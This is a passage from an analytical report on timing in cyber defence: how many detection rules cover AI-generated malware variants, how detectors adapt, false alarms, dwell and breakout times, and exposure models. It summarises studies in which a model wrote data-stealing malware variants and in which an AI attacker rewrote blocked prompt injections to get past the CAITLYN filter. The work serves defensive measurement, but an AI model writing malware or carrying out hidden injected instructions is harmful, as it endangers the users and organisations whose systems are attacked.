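None of the four services had blocked half of the sites after a week, so the median time to a block was longer than seven days for each. The sites included many scams that don't steal passwords, which blocklists may handle worse than ordinary phishing. Some sites may also have gone offline during the week, and a service has little reason to block a dead site. The reports sped up blocking by an unknown amount. The services confirmed that the reports had helped in 412 cases, about a tenth of the total.

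### How many variants one rule covers

The useful numbers are how many rules a set of variants requires and how likely a rule written today is to catch a variant made tomorrow. Security companies often count the variants themselves, and AI makes those counts much larger, but the number of rules defenders must write depends on how much the variants have in common. One rule is enough for 10,000 variants if it matches them all, while 50 variants with nothing in common require 50 rules.

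Some detection rules cover many attack variants. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) studied a security operations centre, a team that watches organisations' networks for attacks, which reported 42 incidents in 390 days. In just four of them, the only rule that helped had been introduced recently. Another rule, written for a banking trojan called Zeus and last updated in 2014, detected an infection by different malware that behaved similarly. *PhishLumos* (2025), a system of AI agents, starts from one phishing address and writes rules for the whole campaign behind it. The rules covered a median of 100 percent of the known addresses in each campaign and were ready a median of 192.8 hours before Japan's incident-response centre confirmed the addresses as malicious. That lead is over human confirmation, and it might be smaller against an automatic blocklist.

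The most direct test with AI-written malware is from May 2026. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had the model Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly write a four-part data-stealing program in the scripting language Lua. They collected 100 versions written from plain instructions and another 100 written from instructions to differ from all earlier versions, and automatic tests confirmed that every version worked. A working version cost $0.41 on average with plain instructions and $0.73 with instructions to differ. Both prices assume the provider's discount for repeated text, without which the second would be $1.16.

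Hortea and colleagues then ran a clustering program, which groups similar files so that an analyst can treat them as one family. Among the versions generated with instructions to differ, it left 88 to 93 percent of the samples ungrouped for three of the four parts, so most would have looked unrelated to an analyst relying on clustering.

But the versions still shared short sequences of code. For two of the four parts, a single rule matched all 100 versions, and the other parts needed at most three rules. Every complete program contains all four parts, so a defender could catch every program with one rule for either of those two parts.

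Several limits make this result more favourable to defenders than a real campaign would be:

- It covers one model and one scripting language.
- Hortea and colleagues examined only the text of the programs, so the study doesn't cover tools that watch what a program does when it runs.
- The search for rules had all 100 samples in view. A real analyst may start with one sample and has to guess which parts will recur.
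- They screened out sequences made up only of standard language terms, but they did not report how often the rules would flag harmless programs.
- Some of what the variants shared came from the experiment's own specification, so variants in a real campaign may have less in common.

A better test would be to write the rule from the first five versions and score it on the other 95. Hortea and colleagues also tried seven small models that run on an ordinary computer. Five never produced a working version of even the first part, and the best succeeded in 5.1 percent of 2,480 attempts. These models are far smaller than the DeepSeek model behind the PaperCut break-ins, so their poor results are weak evidence that attackers need a leading commercial model.

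*LLMalMorph* (2025) used an older open model to rewrite parts of ten Windows malware programs, producing 618 variants. About 73 percent of the variants set off fewer antivirus engines on VirusTotal than the originals did. For the simplest program, the average share of engines that flagged it fell from 72 to 41 percent. The share typically fell 10 to 15 points for several more complex programs and barely moved for some others. For most programs, more than half of the engines still flagged the average variant, so whether a victim was protected depended on which engine they had.

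People spent 13.67 hours repairing the variants so that they would compile, or about 1.3 minutes each. Among the variants that set off fewer engines, the share that still did what the original did ranged from 20 to 86 percent across the ten programs, with an unweighted average of 52 percent. At that average, each variant that still worked and set off fewer engines took roughly three and a half minutes of human labour. The scores measure how much detection drops for a new variant, but not how long the engines took to catch up.

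Neither study measures the rework time, because a variant counts as rework only if it escapes the current defence. If a rule catches a share c of new variants, and each variant takes time t to make and escapes independently of the others, the attacker needs 1/(1 − c) variants on average, so the average rework time is t/(1 − c). If t is ten minutes, a rule that catches half of new variants gives the defender 20 minutes on average, and one that catches 99 percent gives almost 17 hours. At $0.73 a variant, an escape costs an average of about $1.50 against the first rule and $73 against the second. An attacker can save time by running many attempts in parallel, but still has to pay for each one.

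### Whether an update stops the next variant

Catching the variants it was written from is an easy test for a detection rule. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that writes its own rules, and the test of that defence illustrates this problem well. The defence targets prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file so that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. When an attack gets through, CAITLYN has a language model draft a new rule, which it keeps only if the rule catches known attacks without flagging too many harmless texts.

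Four such rules cut the success rate of a set of new attacks from 77–80 percent to about 39 percent. Liang and colleagues then let an AI attacker read the rules and rewrite 113 attacks that the rules had blocked, with five tries for each. In 50 cases the rules matched something the attack needed, such as the address it was meant to reach, so rewriting could not help. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 through, which is 34 percent of all the blocked attacks and 60 percent of those it could change.

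They then fed the 38 successful rewrites back to CAITLYN. One update caught all 38, and the false-positive rate on a set of harmless texts rose from 0.4 to 2.0 percent.

Liang and colleagues report that result only for the 38 rewrites CAITLYN had just learned from. They report no second round in which the attacker rewrote the attacks to evade the updated rules, so it is unclear whether the update would have stopped most new rewrites or whether the attacker could have got another 38 through with five more tries each.

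Another experiment in the same paper tested CAITLYN on unseen attacks, and the gains were much smaller. CAITLYN received attacks from nine families, one family at a time, and Liang and colleagues scored it on 100 other attacks from the same families. Detection rose from 16 to 30 percent, and the false-positive rate stayed at 1.6 percent. When CAITLYN received all the missed attacks at once, it produced no acceptable rules. The 30 percent result suggests that catching 38 out of 38 is a poor guide to performance on unseen attacks. It doesn't predict how the updated rules would do against the rewriting attacker, because these attacks were not rewrites of blocked ones.

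Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, ran the missing rounds for a different kind of defence, a machine-learning detector for Windows malware. An attack program altered malicious files until the detector no longer flagged them. The researchers retrained the detector on those files, let the program attack the new version, and repeated this until the attacks produced few or no new successes. The table gives the share of test files that got past the detector each time.

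| Malware family | Before retraining | After one round | After three to five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 96% | 6% | 0% |
| Strab | 77% | 45% | 2% |
| DCRat | 96% | 90% | 0% |

One round of retraining nearly solved the problem for Mokes but did almost nothing for DCRat. Testing only on the old DCRat variants could easily have missed this failure. After more rounds, the detector stopped nearly everything, which is good news for defenders who have the resources to attack their own systems repeatedly before criminals do.

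The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 files per family, and with sets that small, a result of zero could still mean a true evasion rate of up to about 6 percent. Jurečková and colleagues also report that the average number of attempts per success against Strab rose from 31 to 3,118, but the second figure seems to be based on a single file. The attack program chose from a fixed set of changes, which a detector can learn to recognize. An AI model that rewrites code has more options, and nobody has shown that repeated retraining would teach a detector to recognize them all.

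### The price in false alarms

The quickest way to cut adaptation time is to skip the fourth step of the cycle and ship rules without testing them, but this leads to false alarms later. Suppose an AI agent reads 10,000 texts a day, ten of them malicious, and its filter catches all ten. At CAITLYN's original false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, the filter also blocks about 40 harmless texts, so one in five blocked texts is malicious. At 2.0 percent, it blocks about 200 harmless texts, and fewer than one in twenty blocked texts is malicious. All the false-positive rates that Liang and colleagues give for this set of harmless texts are multiples of 0.4 percent, which suggests that the set holds 250 texts. If so, the number of false alarms rose from one to five, too few to estimate the rate precisely.

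Analysts already have more alerts than they can read. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 percent, or about two to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49 percent were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason.

The usual remedy is to add an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular program or account. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran tracked exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, the main public collection of Sigma rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 87 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long in rules that were the only cover for an attack technique as in other rules. An attacker without special privileges could meet the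 conditions of nearly two thirds of the exclusions that refer to a file's location or name, and so avoid the alert.

A measurement that stops when the rule ships misses any later loss of coverage. A rule can catch a variant in March and miss it in June because somebody added an exclusion in May, even though the attacker changed nothing. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) found that rules often move back and forth between wider coverage and fewer false alarms for years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran note that the published median of 114.5 hours for restoring a narrowed rule covers only the rules that somebody did restore, just as an average over closed tickets leaves out the open ones. To catch lapses, a defender could replay old samples against the current rules every month and log which samples the rules no longer catch.

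Automation can speed up rule writing without losing precision, but so far only for some flaws. Shoaib and colleagues built a tool that turns a public exploit into detection rules without running it, which could in principle remove most of the 22-day wait for a first rule. Its strictest rules, which match evidence of the exploit itself, raised no alarms on 27,081 requests from ordinary use and web crawlers, but covered only 12 of the 45 flaws. Adding looser rules, which match any request to the vulnerable page, raised coverage to 43, but an analyst still has to check the requests they flag. A cruder version of the tool, which made a rule from every piece of fixed text in the exploit, flagged 676 legitimate requests.

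A detection rule that raises no false alarms in 27,081 requests could still have a true false-alarm rate of about one in 9,000. At that rate, a site with ten million requests a day would see around 1,100 false alarms daily. Before shipping, a rule therefore has to be tested on far more requests than most published tests use, and the time this takes should count toward the adaptation time.

### A simple model of the race

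Adaptation time T is how long defenders take to catch a new variant, and rework time R is how long the attacker takes to build the next one. If the attacker starts each variant only after defenders catch the last one, the attacker goes undetected for a share T/(T + R) of the time, and systems are protected for the rest. If T is two days and R is 30 days, the attacker is undetected 6 percent of the time. That share rises to 67 percent if AI cuts R to one day, then falls to 9 percent if defenders cut T to 0.1 days, or 2.4 hours.

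The share of time an attacker goes undetected depends only on the ratio of the two times. If the attacker becomes 30 times faster, the defender must also become 30 times faster to bring that share back to 6 percent. In this example, the defender would have to cut the total time for analysis, testing and installation from two days to 1.6 hours. The 22-day median for public rules can't substitute for T, because it starts when an exploit is published and ends before anybody installs the rule. But a delay of that length would leave an attacker who needs one day to make a new variant undetected 96 percent of the time.

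The model assumes that the defence takes effect everywhere at once. Real systems install rules at different times, so T needs its own curve, as patching does. The model also assumes that the attacker notices immediately when a rule starts to work. An attacker who takes a week to notice that there are no new victims has a longer R than the cost of a variant would suggest. Finally, the model assumes that R is the same for every variant, but in the Strab experiment escapes had become rare by the last round.

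Some attackers make a new variant for each victim without waiting for detection. A rule based on one of these variants comes too late to protect its victim, so the only defence is a rule that catches variants nobody has seen. In this case the share c matters and T hardly matters. Similarly, a phishing site that stays up for an hour is gone long before a two-day rule cycle ends, so the model would give a share of undetected time of 100 percent whatever the attacker's rework time.

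The model is least accurate when attackers keep producing variants while the current one is still in use. In that case, if R is longer than T, the undetected share is T/R. If R is shorter, the attacker always has a fresh variant and the share is 100 percent.

| T | R | Attacker waits until caught | Attacker works ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 30 days | 6% | 7% |
| 2 days | 1 day | 67% | 100% |
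| 0.1 days | 1 day | 9% | 10% |

Working ahead made little difference when rework was slow, which may be why the simple model seemed adequate. It matters a great deal once attackers can make a variant faster than defenders can write a rule.

A stockpile is the extreme case. An attacker with 100 variants that each need a separate rule can stay undetected for 200 days if T is two days, and for ten days if T is 0.1 days. At the prices Hortea and colleagues measured, 100 variants cost $73. But if one rule catches them all, as it did in their experiment, the attacker gets two days instead of 200 for the same money. The value of a stockpile depends on how many rules it takes to cover it, and the number of files hardly matters.

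Defenders can't see an attacker's stockpile of variants directly, but they can measure the gap between a rule's release and the appearance of the first variant that evades it. In the Cloudflare contest, that gap was two days or less for one set of rules. If the gaps in real campaigns are regularly shorter than the time needed to make and test a variant, the attackers probably had the next one ready.

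## Measuring how long intruders stay unnoticed

When patches and detection rules arrive too late to keep an intruder out, the next interval to measure is dwell time, the number of days the intruder spends inside the network before the victim finds out. The most widely quoted figure comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before.

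### Dating the break-in

The end of a dwell time is usually easy to date, because somebody remembers the alert, the call from the police or the ransom note. Investigators have to reconstruct the start by working backwards through login records, network logs and file dates, and they count from the earliest trace of the intruder they can find.

That trace may be much younger than the break-in. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, according to Mandiant, while intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a back door for network equipment and similar devices, lasted 393 days on average. An investigator with 90 days of logs would see less than a quarter of such an intrusion. Some intruders also clear the logs or falsify file dates, and the network devices they hide on have little storage and can't run ordinary security software. Missing records make the measured dwell time too short, so a company that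 starts keeping logs for two years may see its measured dwell time rise even though it is no slower to notice intruders.

The sample also misses many of the shortest stays and all of those still going on. It consists of targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated during 2025, so a victim appears only if somebody found the intruder and Mandiant took the case. A company whose own staff remove an intruder within the hour seldom needs an outside firm, and an intruder nobody has found has no recorded dwell time. If a security team starts searching for hidden intruders and finds one who has been there for a year, that adds a long case to the figures.

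A different sample gives a very different result. Binary Defense's *The Metric to Anchor Your Agentic SOC Evaluation On*, a security vendor's article, cites IBM's 2025 estimate that organisations took about 181 days to identify a breach. That figure is a mean, not a median, and it is based on self-reports from a broader group of organisations.

### Why the median rose in 2025

Mandiant also records who noticed the intruder first, and the table adds its medians for each group. The 2024 medians come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025*, and the 2025 medians come from Help Net Security and Binary Defense.

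| Who noticed first | Share of cases, 2024 | Share of cases, 2025 | Median, 2024 | Median, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or tools | 43% | 52% | 10 days | 9 days |
| An outsider, such as the police | 43% | 34% | 26 days | 25 days |
| The attacker, by announcing the attack | 14% | 14% | 5 days | – |
| All cases | 100% | 100% | 11 days | 14 days |

The median fell by a day in both of the larger groups, and more victims found the intruder themselves, which is the faster of the two routes, but the overall median rose by three days. This can happen because the slower half of each group can become much slower without moving that group's median, and the cases that attackers announced may also have lasted longer. Mandiant saw slightly fewer cases that ended within a week and more that lasted between a week and six months.

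Mandiant attributes the rise mostly to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The median was 122 days for each. Both kinds of intruder want to stay, so they avoid doing anything conspicuous.

A few long espionage cases can raise the median dwell time even if every defender is as fast as before. Suppose a response firm handles five ordinary cases, with dwell times of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 days. The median and mean are both 11 days. The next year it handles five cases with the same dwell times and three espionage cases of 122 days each. The median rises to 12.5 days and the mean to almost 53.

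Judging by Mandiant's figures, this effect could explain the whole rise. Espionage groups went from 8 to 16 percent of the attacker groups it saw. If their share of cases also rose by eight points, all the additional cases lasted longer than the median, and nothing else changed, the 2025 median would equal the 54th percentile for 2024, since half of all cases is 54 percent of the remaining 92 percent. That would be 14 days if about one case in 25 ended between day 11 and day 14 in 2024, which is quite plausible. The weak point is that Mandiant counts groups here, and a group may account for one case or dozens.

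Even after two increases, the median is about a tenth of what it was in 2015. Mandiant reported 146 days that year, 16 in 2022 and 10 in 2023. The rise to 11 in 2024 was the first since Mandiant began the series in 2010.

### When a shorter dwell time is bad news

Better defence may not explain all of that long fall. A ransomware crew encrypts the victim's files and demands money, which reveals the intrusion. In 2025 the attackers were the first to tell the victim in 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases. The victims noticed first in 41 percent, and outsiders did in 15 percent.

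The dwell time ends on the day the victim learns of the attack, even if they learn of it from a ransom note. If we add three ransomware cases that each end after five days, the 2024 median for attacks that the attacker announced, to the five ordinary cases, the overall median falls from 11 days to 9.5, even though three more companies have lost their files. If a crew does its damage in two days instead of five, the average falls further. AI could well help crews do that, and a falling dwell time would then reflect faster attackers.

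A better comparison between years holds the mix of cases fixed. This is easier with shares than with medians, because the medians of different groups can't simply be averaged. Suppose that in two consecutive years, victims discover 60 percent of ransomware cases and 10 percent of espionage cases within a week. If the first year has 90 ransomware cases and 10 espionage cases, the overall share is 55 percent. If the second has 80 and 20, the overall share falls to 50 percent, even though victims discovered each type of case as quickly as before. Applying the first year's mix to both years gives 55 percent each time. The ransomware share should also leave out cases that the attackers announced, or count them as failures to notice.

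### The hand-off from one intruder to another

Many ransomware attacks involve two groups. The first gets into many networks by simple means, such as malicious advertisements or fake browser updates, then passes access to the second, which does the serious damage. Mandiant reports that the median time between the first group's entry and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

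The time between one group breaking in and handing its access to a second group fell by a factor of 1,300 in three years, to 22 seconds. People working faster could not plausibly account for a fall that large, and Mandiant attributes it to closer cooperation between the groups. The first group used to advertise its access on criminal forums and wait for a buyer. Now it often installs the second group's malware or hidden connection during the initial infection, which is frequently automatic. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, so the fall is poor evidence of how AI affects attack speed.

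Defenders can have longer than 22 seconds to react, because the second group may wait before using its access, and the damage may begin days later. Only some intrusions involve a hand-off. An earlier compromise by another group was the way in for 10 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated and for 30 percent of those related to ransomware. The 30 percent is double the previous year's share.

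Mandiant advises security teams to treat minor alerts, such as a fake browser update on one laptop, as urgent and to clean the machine before an attacker starts operating it by hand. Such an infection used to be a small problem that could wait a few hours, but it may now already contain a ransomware crew's tools.

### The time to spread within a network

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another on the same network. The security company CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018. The latest average, for criminal intrusions in 2025, is 29 minutes, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds (CrowdStrike, 2026). The average was 48 minutes in 2024, so it fell by 40 percent, which CrowdStrike describes as a 65 percent increase in speed.

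*AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) traces average breakout time back to 1 hour 58 minutes in CrowdStrike's 2018 report. The recent averages cover only criminal groups, and the early one may not, so the trend from 2024 to 2025 is safer to use than the trend since 2018. The record of 27 seconds is a poor guide to typical attacks. SC Media's *Accelerated breakout time via AI has made it nearly impossible for humans* points out that nobody developed, tested and deployed an exploit in that time.

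A less obvious weakness of the average is that it omits intruders whom defenders stop on the first machine, because they never spread and so have no breakout time. Suppose five intruders would need 10, 20, 30, 60 and 120 minutes to spread. If nobody stops them, the average is 48 minutes. If defenders start stopping every intruder still on the first machine after 90 minutes, the slowest one drops out and the average becomes 30 minutes. CrowdStrike reported almost the same fall, which in this example results entirely from better defence. There is no evidence that this happened in 2025, but the average alone can't rule it out. A Kaplan–Meier estimate, as used for unpatched servers, corrects the problem by keeping each stopped intruder in the calculation up to the moment defenders stopped it.

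CrowdStrike is giving up breakout time as a measure. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, told a conference in September 2026 that "breakout time is over", and its president, Michael Sentonas, said there was no gap left to measure. CrowdStrike's own evidence is less extreme. In a campaign against Argentine healthcare organisations, an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked it, but it needed another 17 minutes to take five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins. Even the PaperCut attacker's agents needed at least five minutes to gain full control of a network.

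Other figures from 2026 describe single incidents. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that one criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Moses told the same conference about an agent that completed a whole attack on an Amazon decoy in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. A decoy is built to let attackers in, so this time is close to a lower limit for an attack of that kind.

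Comparisons with earlier years will soon be harder. CrowdStrike's yearly threat-hunting report used to count only intrusions in which a person typed the commands, but the August 2026 edition also counts automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). The new count is more realistic, but including automated attacks will probably shorten the average time even if each kind of attack is as fast as before.

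One proposed replacement is the number of commands an attacker issues per hour. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike puts it at dozens for a person and about 1,500 for an AI agent. This rate measures activity, and it would probably have been high for the agents in Unit 42's case even though they broke into nothing.

### From the first usable alert to containment

Defenders can influence the time between a warning and the moment the intruder loses access, but few published figures cover it. The common "time to detect" stops when an alert appears. According to The Hacker News (2026), the alert then waits in a queue, and a thorough investigation takes another 20 to 40 minutes of work. This estimate is rough, but even 20 minutes is most of an average breakout time.

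An attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run non-profit, shows how much the choice of interval matters. In September 2026, attackers used two zero-days to take control of its helpdesk system, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. According to Columbus, DIVD reported 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to its first response and nine more hours to contain it. Detection made up about 1 percent of the total. The volunteers had to gather in person, so a company with a night shift should respond faster. DIVD credits its network segmentation and its response team with keeping the attackers from going deeper.

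Even these times depend on an unclear starting point. Columbus dates the attack to 21 September, while *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that DIVD noticed suspicious activity on 24 September. The 19 minutes may run from something the attackers did on the 24th. Or a system may have raised an alert on the 21st that nobody read for three days, in which case the time from alert to containment was much longer than 28 hours.

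An organisation can avoid this confusion by recording five things for every intrusion:

- the earliest trace of the intruder, and how far back the logs go
- the first alert that somebody could have acted on, whether or not anybody read it
- the time at which a person or an automatic system began to respond
- the time at which the intruder lost the last way in
- the type of case, and who noticed it first

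The second entry needs a rule that the organisation sets in advance, because an investigator who already knows the outcome can nearly always find some early alert that looks meaningful. A workable rule is to count an alert only if it named a particular machine or account and the team's written procedures required someone to look at it. Containment should mean that the intruder has lost access, since a team can close a ticket while another back door is still open.

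Teams should report the median and the slowest tenth of the interval from the second entry to the fourth for each type of case, counting open cases as unfinished. A team that switches off its most sensitive alerts will start the clock later and appear to respond faster, so teams should also report the share of intrusions that produced no usable alert before the damage. For criminal intrusions, the team can also count how often it contained the intruder before the first spread to another machine. This share compares intruder and defender within the same case, while setting one company's average breakout time against another's average response time does not.

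This method works poorly for espionage and the North Korean IT workers. An employee with a false identity and a valid password may never set off an alert, so the measurement would have no starting point. Dwell time is still the better measure for those cases, as long as it is reported separately from the ransomware figures.

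## Combining the intervals into exposure and following it over time

Subtracting one average interval from another can give a misleading measure of exposure, because it ignores the systems that are patched later than average. If attacks begin 32 days after a patch comes out and half of the affected systems have the patch after 43 days, the subtraction gives 11 days of exposure. With the 63 days from patch to attack that Mandiant reports for 2018, it gives −20 days, which would mean that every system was patched about three weeks before attacks began. But if owners patch at a steady rate with a half-life of 43 days, more than a third of the systems are still unpatched on day 63.

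Subtracting the average attack date from the average patch date doesn't measure exposure correctly. A system patched before the first attack has zero exposure, not negative exposure, so it can't offset one patched late. Suppose attacks on flaw A begin on day 2 and its patch arrives on day 30, while attacks on flaw B begin on day 100 and its patch arrives on day 10. The average attack falls on day 51 and the average patch on day 20, so the owners appear to be a month ahead, even though flaw A was open to attack for 28 days.

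Adding averages is also unreliable when they cover different flaws. Shoaib and colleagues report that exploit code for serious flaws on CISA's list came out a median of 12 days after disclosure, and that the first public detection rule came a median of 22 days after the exploit. The 12 days describe flaws on CISA's list that have public exploit code, while the 22 days describe 33 flaws picked for testing a tool, so adding the two does not show that defenders wait 34 days for a rule. Nobody has measured the total time from disclosure to detection rule for either set.

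Averages also suggest an order of events that most flaws don't follow. *The Flaw of Averages in Averaging Flaws* (Baker, 2021) describes 473 attacked flaws for which the security data firm Cyentia had dated six events, from the reservation of the CVE number to the first attack. Only 16 percent of the flaws followed the most common order. On the median timeline, exploit code was published about a month after the patch, but an owner who counted on having that month would have been too late for two thirds of the flaws. For a quarter of the flaws, the exploit code came out before the patch.

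### Exposure as an area

A better method follows each system separately. For one flaw, it counts the days each system is unpatched while an attack is in use, then adds them up over all systems. The total, in system-days, is the exposure. If S(t) is the share of systems still unpatched t days after the patch came out, and attacks begin on day a, the average exposure per system is the integral of S(t) from a onwards.

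The integral has a simple form if patching is exponential, which means that owners patch the same fraction of the remaining systems every day. With a half-life of H days, S(t) is 2^(−t/H), and the exposure per system is:

- (H/ln 2) × 2^(−a/H), if attacks begin on the day of the patch or later
- |a| + H/ln 2, if attacks begin |a| days before the patch, since nobody can install it during those days

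The table below uses 43 days, Verizon's latest median. That median probably counts only closed tickets, so a true half-life would be longer. The table shows how the measure behaves and doesn't estimate anyone's real exposure.

| Attacks begin | Subtracting the averages (half-life 43 days) | Exposure per system, half-life 43 days | Exposure per system, half-life 21.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 63 | −20 days | 22 days | 4 days |
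| Day 32 | 11 days | 37 days | 11 days |
| Day 5 | 38 days | 57 days | 26 days |
| Day 0 | 43 days | 62 days | 31 days |
| Day −7 | 50 days | 69 days | 38 days |

When attacks start a day earlier, average exposure per system grows by the share of systems unpatched on that day, so it grows by at most one day. Moving the first attack from day 32 to day 5 adds 20 days per system. Moving it from day 5 to the minute the patch appears adds less than five days, or 8 percent. With attacks starting on day 5, halving the patching half-life removes 31 of the 57 days of exposure. Once attacks start within a week of the patch, starting them earlier adds little exposure, and the total depends mostly on how fast defenders patch.

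Attackers can still gain by starting long before the patch, because each earlier day of attacks adds a full day of exposure for every system. The WinRAR flaw, which attackers used for 110 days before disclosure, would score 172 days at a patching half-life of 43 days, and faster patching could cut only 62 of those days. Early attacks usually hit a few chosen targets, though, so the 110 days overstate the danger to most owners.

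The choice of start date also has a fairly small effect on the measure. For PHP2Shell, the first recorded attempt came four days before the patch and the first confirmed success three days after it. At a half-life of 43 days, the exposure is 66 days counted from the first attempt and 59 days counted from the first success, a difference of about a tenth.

Exposure has to be calculated for each flaw before averaging. If attackers use half of the flaws on day 0 and half on day 64, the average start is day 32, but the average exposure is 42 days, not the 37 in the table. For similar reasons, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy don't average positive and negative intervals together. After removing unreliable dates, they found that the first evidence of a patch came before the first evidence of attack for 307 flaws, by a median of 188 days, and after it for 59 flaws, by a median of 7.6 days. A single median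 for all 366 would put the patch somewhere between one and six months ahead of the attack and hide the 59 flaws that attackers used when no fix was on record.

### What a long tail adds

Real patching is not exponential, because some systems stay unpatched for years. Suppose a tenth of the systems get no patch for a year, and the rest get theirs a little faster than before, so that the overall half-life is still 43 days. With attacks from day 5, exposure over the year is 79 days per system, compared with 57 if patching were exponential. The slow tenth accounts for 45 percent of the total. Halving the half-life of the other systems therefore cuts exposure by only 30 percent, whereas halving it for all systems under exponential patching cuts exposure by more than half. If the slow tenth stays unpatched for a second year, total exposure reaches 116 days per system, and that tenth accounts for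 more than 60 percent of it.

Qualys's figures for 2023–24 have a long tail. Owners had closed half of the instances, each one flaw on one machine, by about 12 days after CISA listed the flaw. An exponential curve with that half-life would give an average exposure of about 17 days per instance. A smooth decline through the published points for the listing day and days 7, 28 and 364 gives about 58 days over the first year, three quarters of it after day 28. The exact figure depends on the curve between days 28 and 364, where Qualys gives no points, but no plausible curve gives a figure close to 17 days.

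Patching can also plateau early. Shoaib and colleagues cite measurements of Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in the software that encrypts much web traffic. Exploit attempts began within a day, and patching of popular websites levelled off after about two weeks.

The late part of the curve matters because attackers sometimes keep exploiting a flaw for years. Singh and Yadav (2026), in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope*, recorded attack traffic reaching unused internet addresses in India. Log4Shell is a flaw in a widely used Java logging library that became public in December 2021. Attempts to exploit it were still arriving in October 2025, from a shrinking set of recurring sources that disguised their attacks more. The exposure figure should therefore cover a fixed period, such as one year, and a second figure should give the share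 of systems still unpatched at the end of it.

### Rules, attack volume and dwell time

A detection rule reduces exposure without any patching. If c(t) is the share of unpatched systems protected by a working rule on day t, exposure is the integral of S(t) × (1 − c(t)). In the case with a half-life of 43 days and attacks from day 5, a rule that protects half of the unpatched systems from day 10 cuts exposure from 57 days to 31, nearly as much as if owners had patched twice as fast. If a new variant then gets past the rule on day 30 and the vendor needs two weeks to fix it, exposure rises by about four days. The time taken to adapt to each variant therefore adds to exposure, and if variants are frequent, it can cancel most of what the rule gained.

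Exposure is measured in days and doesn't reflect how many attacks arrive on each of them. If an exposed system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being broken into each day, 1,000 systems exposed for 57 days each will suffer about six break-ins. If AI agents let attackers try three times as many targets a day, there will be about 17, even if the speed of exploits and patching stays the same. So the finding that faster exploits add little doesn't extend to cheaper labour for attackers, which multiplies the harm from every exposed day. The harm also grows with dwell time, since the total number of days intruders spend inside networks is the number of break-ins times the mean dwell time. The median won't work here because a few very long stays make up much of the total.

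*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) takes the growth in attackers further with a mathematical model in which they multiply while flaws remain open. Defenders can reduce the number of exploits by finding flaws faster or patching them faster. In one version of the model, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the discovery rate and the patching rate, so the slower of the two sets the limit. With a fixed budget, exploits are fewest when the two rates are equal. In a numerical example, AI speeds up patching but discovery lags, and the expected number of exploits goes from finite to unbounded. The model is not based on field data, and it assumes that attackers multiply freely. Still, it gives a reason to doubt any plan that speeds up only the step that is easiest to automate.

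### The CVE Wayback Machine

*The CVE Wayback Machine* (Pauley and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful attempt so far to compare attacks with defences day by day. Its numbers are out of date because it predates AI agents that write exploits, but its method would work as well today.

Pauley and colleagues ran an internet telescope, a set of computers that offer no service and record whatever is sent to them. About 300 rented servers were running in Amazon's cloud at any time, each for roughly ten minutes before another replaced it at a new address. Between March 2021 and March 2023 the telescope recorded 3 terabytes of traffic at 5 million addresses. They then ran Cisco's network detection rules over the stored traffic, which let them find attacks made before the rules were written. After discarding rules that raised false alarms, they had about 146,000 attack attempts on 63 flaws in products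 from 40 vendors.

They judged the order of events with CERT/CC's skill score, which is 0 when events fall in the safe order as often as expected by chance. Their main result is that the defence was in place before the first attack for 56 percent of the flaws. The rate expected by chance is 19 percent, so the skill is (0.56 − 0.19)/(1 − 0.19), or 0.46. The average skill over nine pairs of events was 0.37. The only pair that did worse than chance was exploit code becoming public before the first attack, which happened for 39 percent of the flaws against an expected 50 percent.

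When they counted attack attempts instead of flaws, a defence was in place for 95 percent of the attempts. The two figures differ so much because the 56 percent depends only on the first attack on each flaw, while the 95 percent includes every attack. Suppose attackers first use a flaw on a Monday and the rule arrives on Thursday. If 5 of every 100 attacks on that flaw come before Thursday, the flaw is left out of the 56 percent, but 95 of every 100 attacks on it count as defended. When a rule came late, it was often by only a few days, while attackers kept sending the same attacks for months or years. The 95 percent also gives more weight to popular flaws, since one with 10,000 recorded attempts counts 10,000 times.

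Both figures depend on what "defence" means. Pauley and colleagues could not see patches being installed, so they used the release of a detection rule as the defence and assumed that every network installed it at once. Cisco's paying customers may come close to that, but others received the rules 30 days late. Half of the undefended attempts came within 30 days of publication, so a delay of that length would lower the 95 percent considerably. The method also finds attacks only through rules, so it misses variants that no rule matched and flaws that never got a rule. In this respect, the 95 percent is an upper limit.

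In December 2021, Cisco had to issue several batches of rules for Log4Shell because attackers found new ways to phrase the attack that earlier batches did not match. A telescope can measure how long defenders took to adapt to these variants by comparing the date of the first attack each batch caught with the date the batch was released, which patch records can't do.

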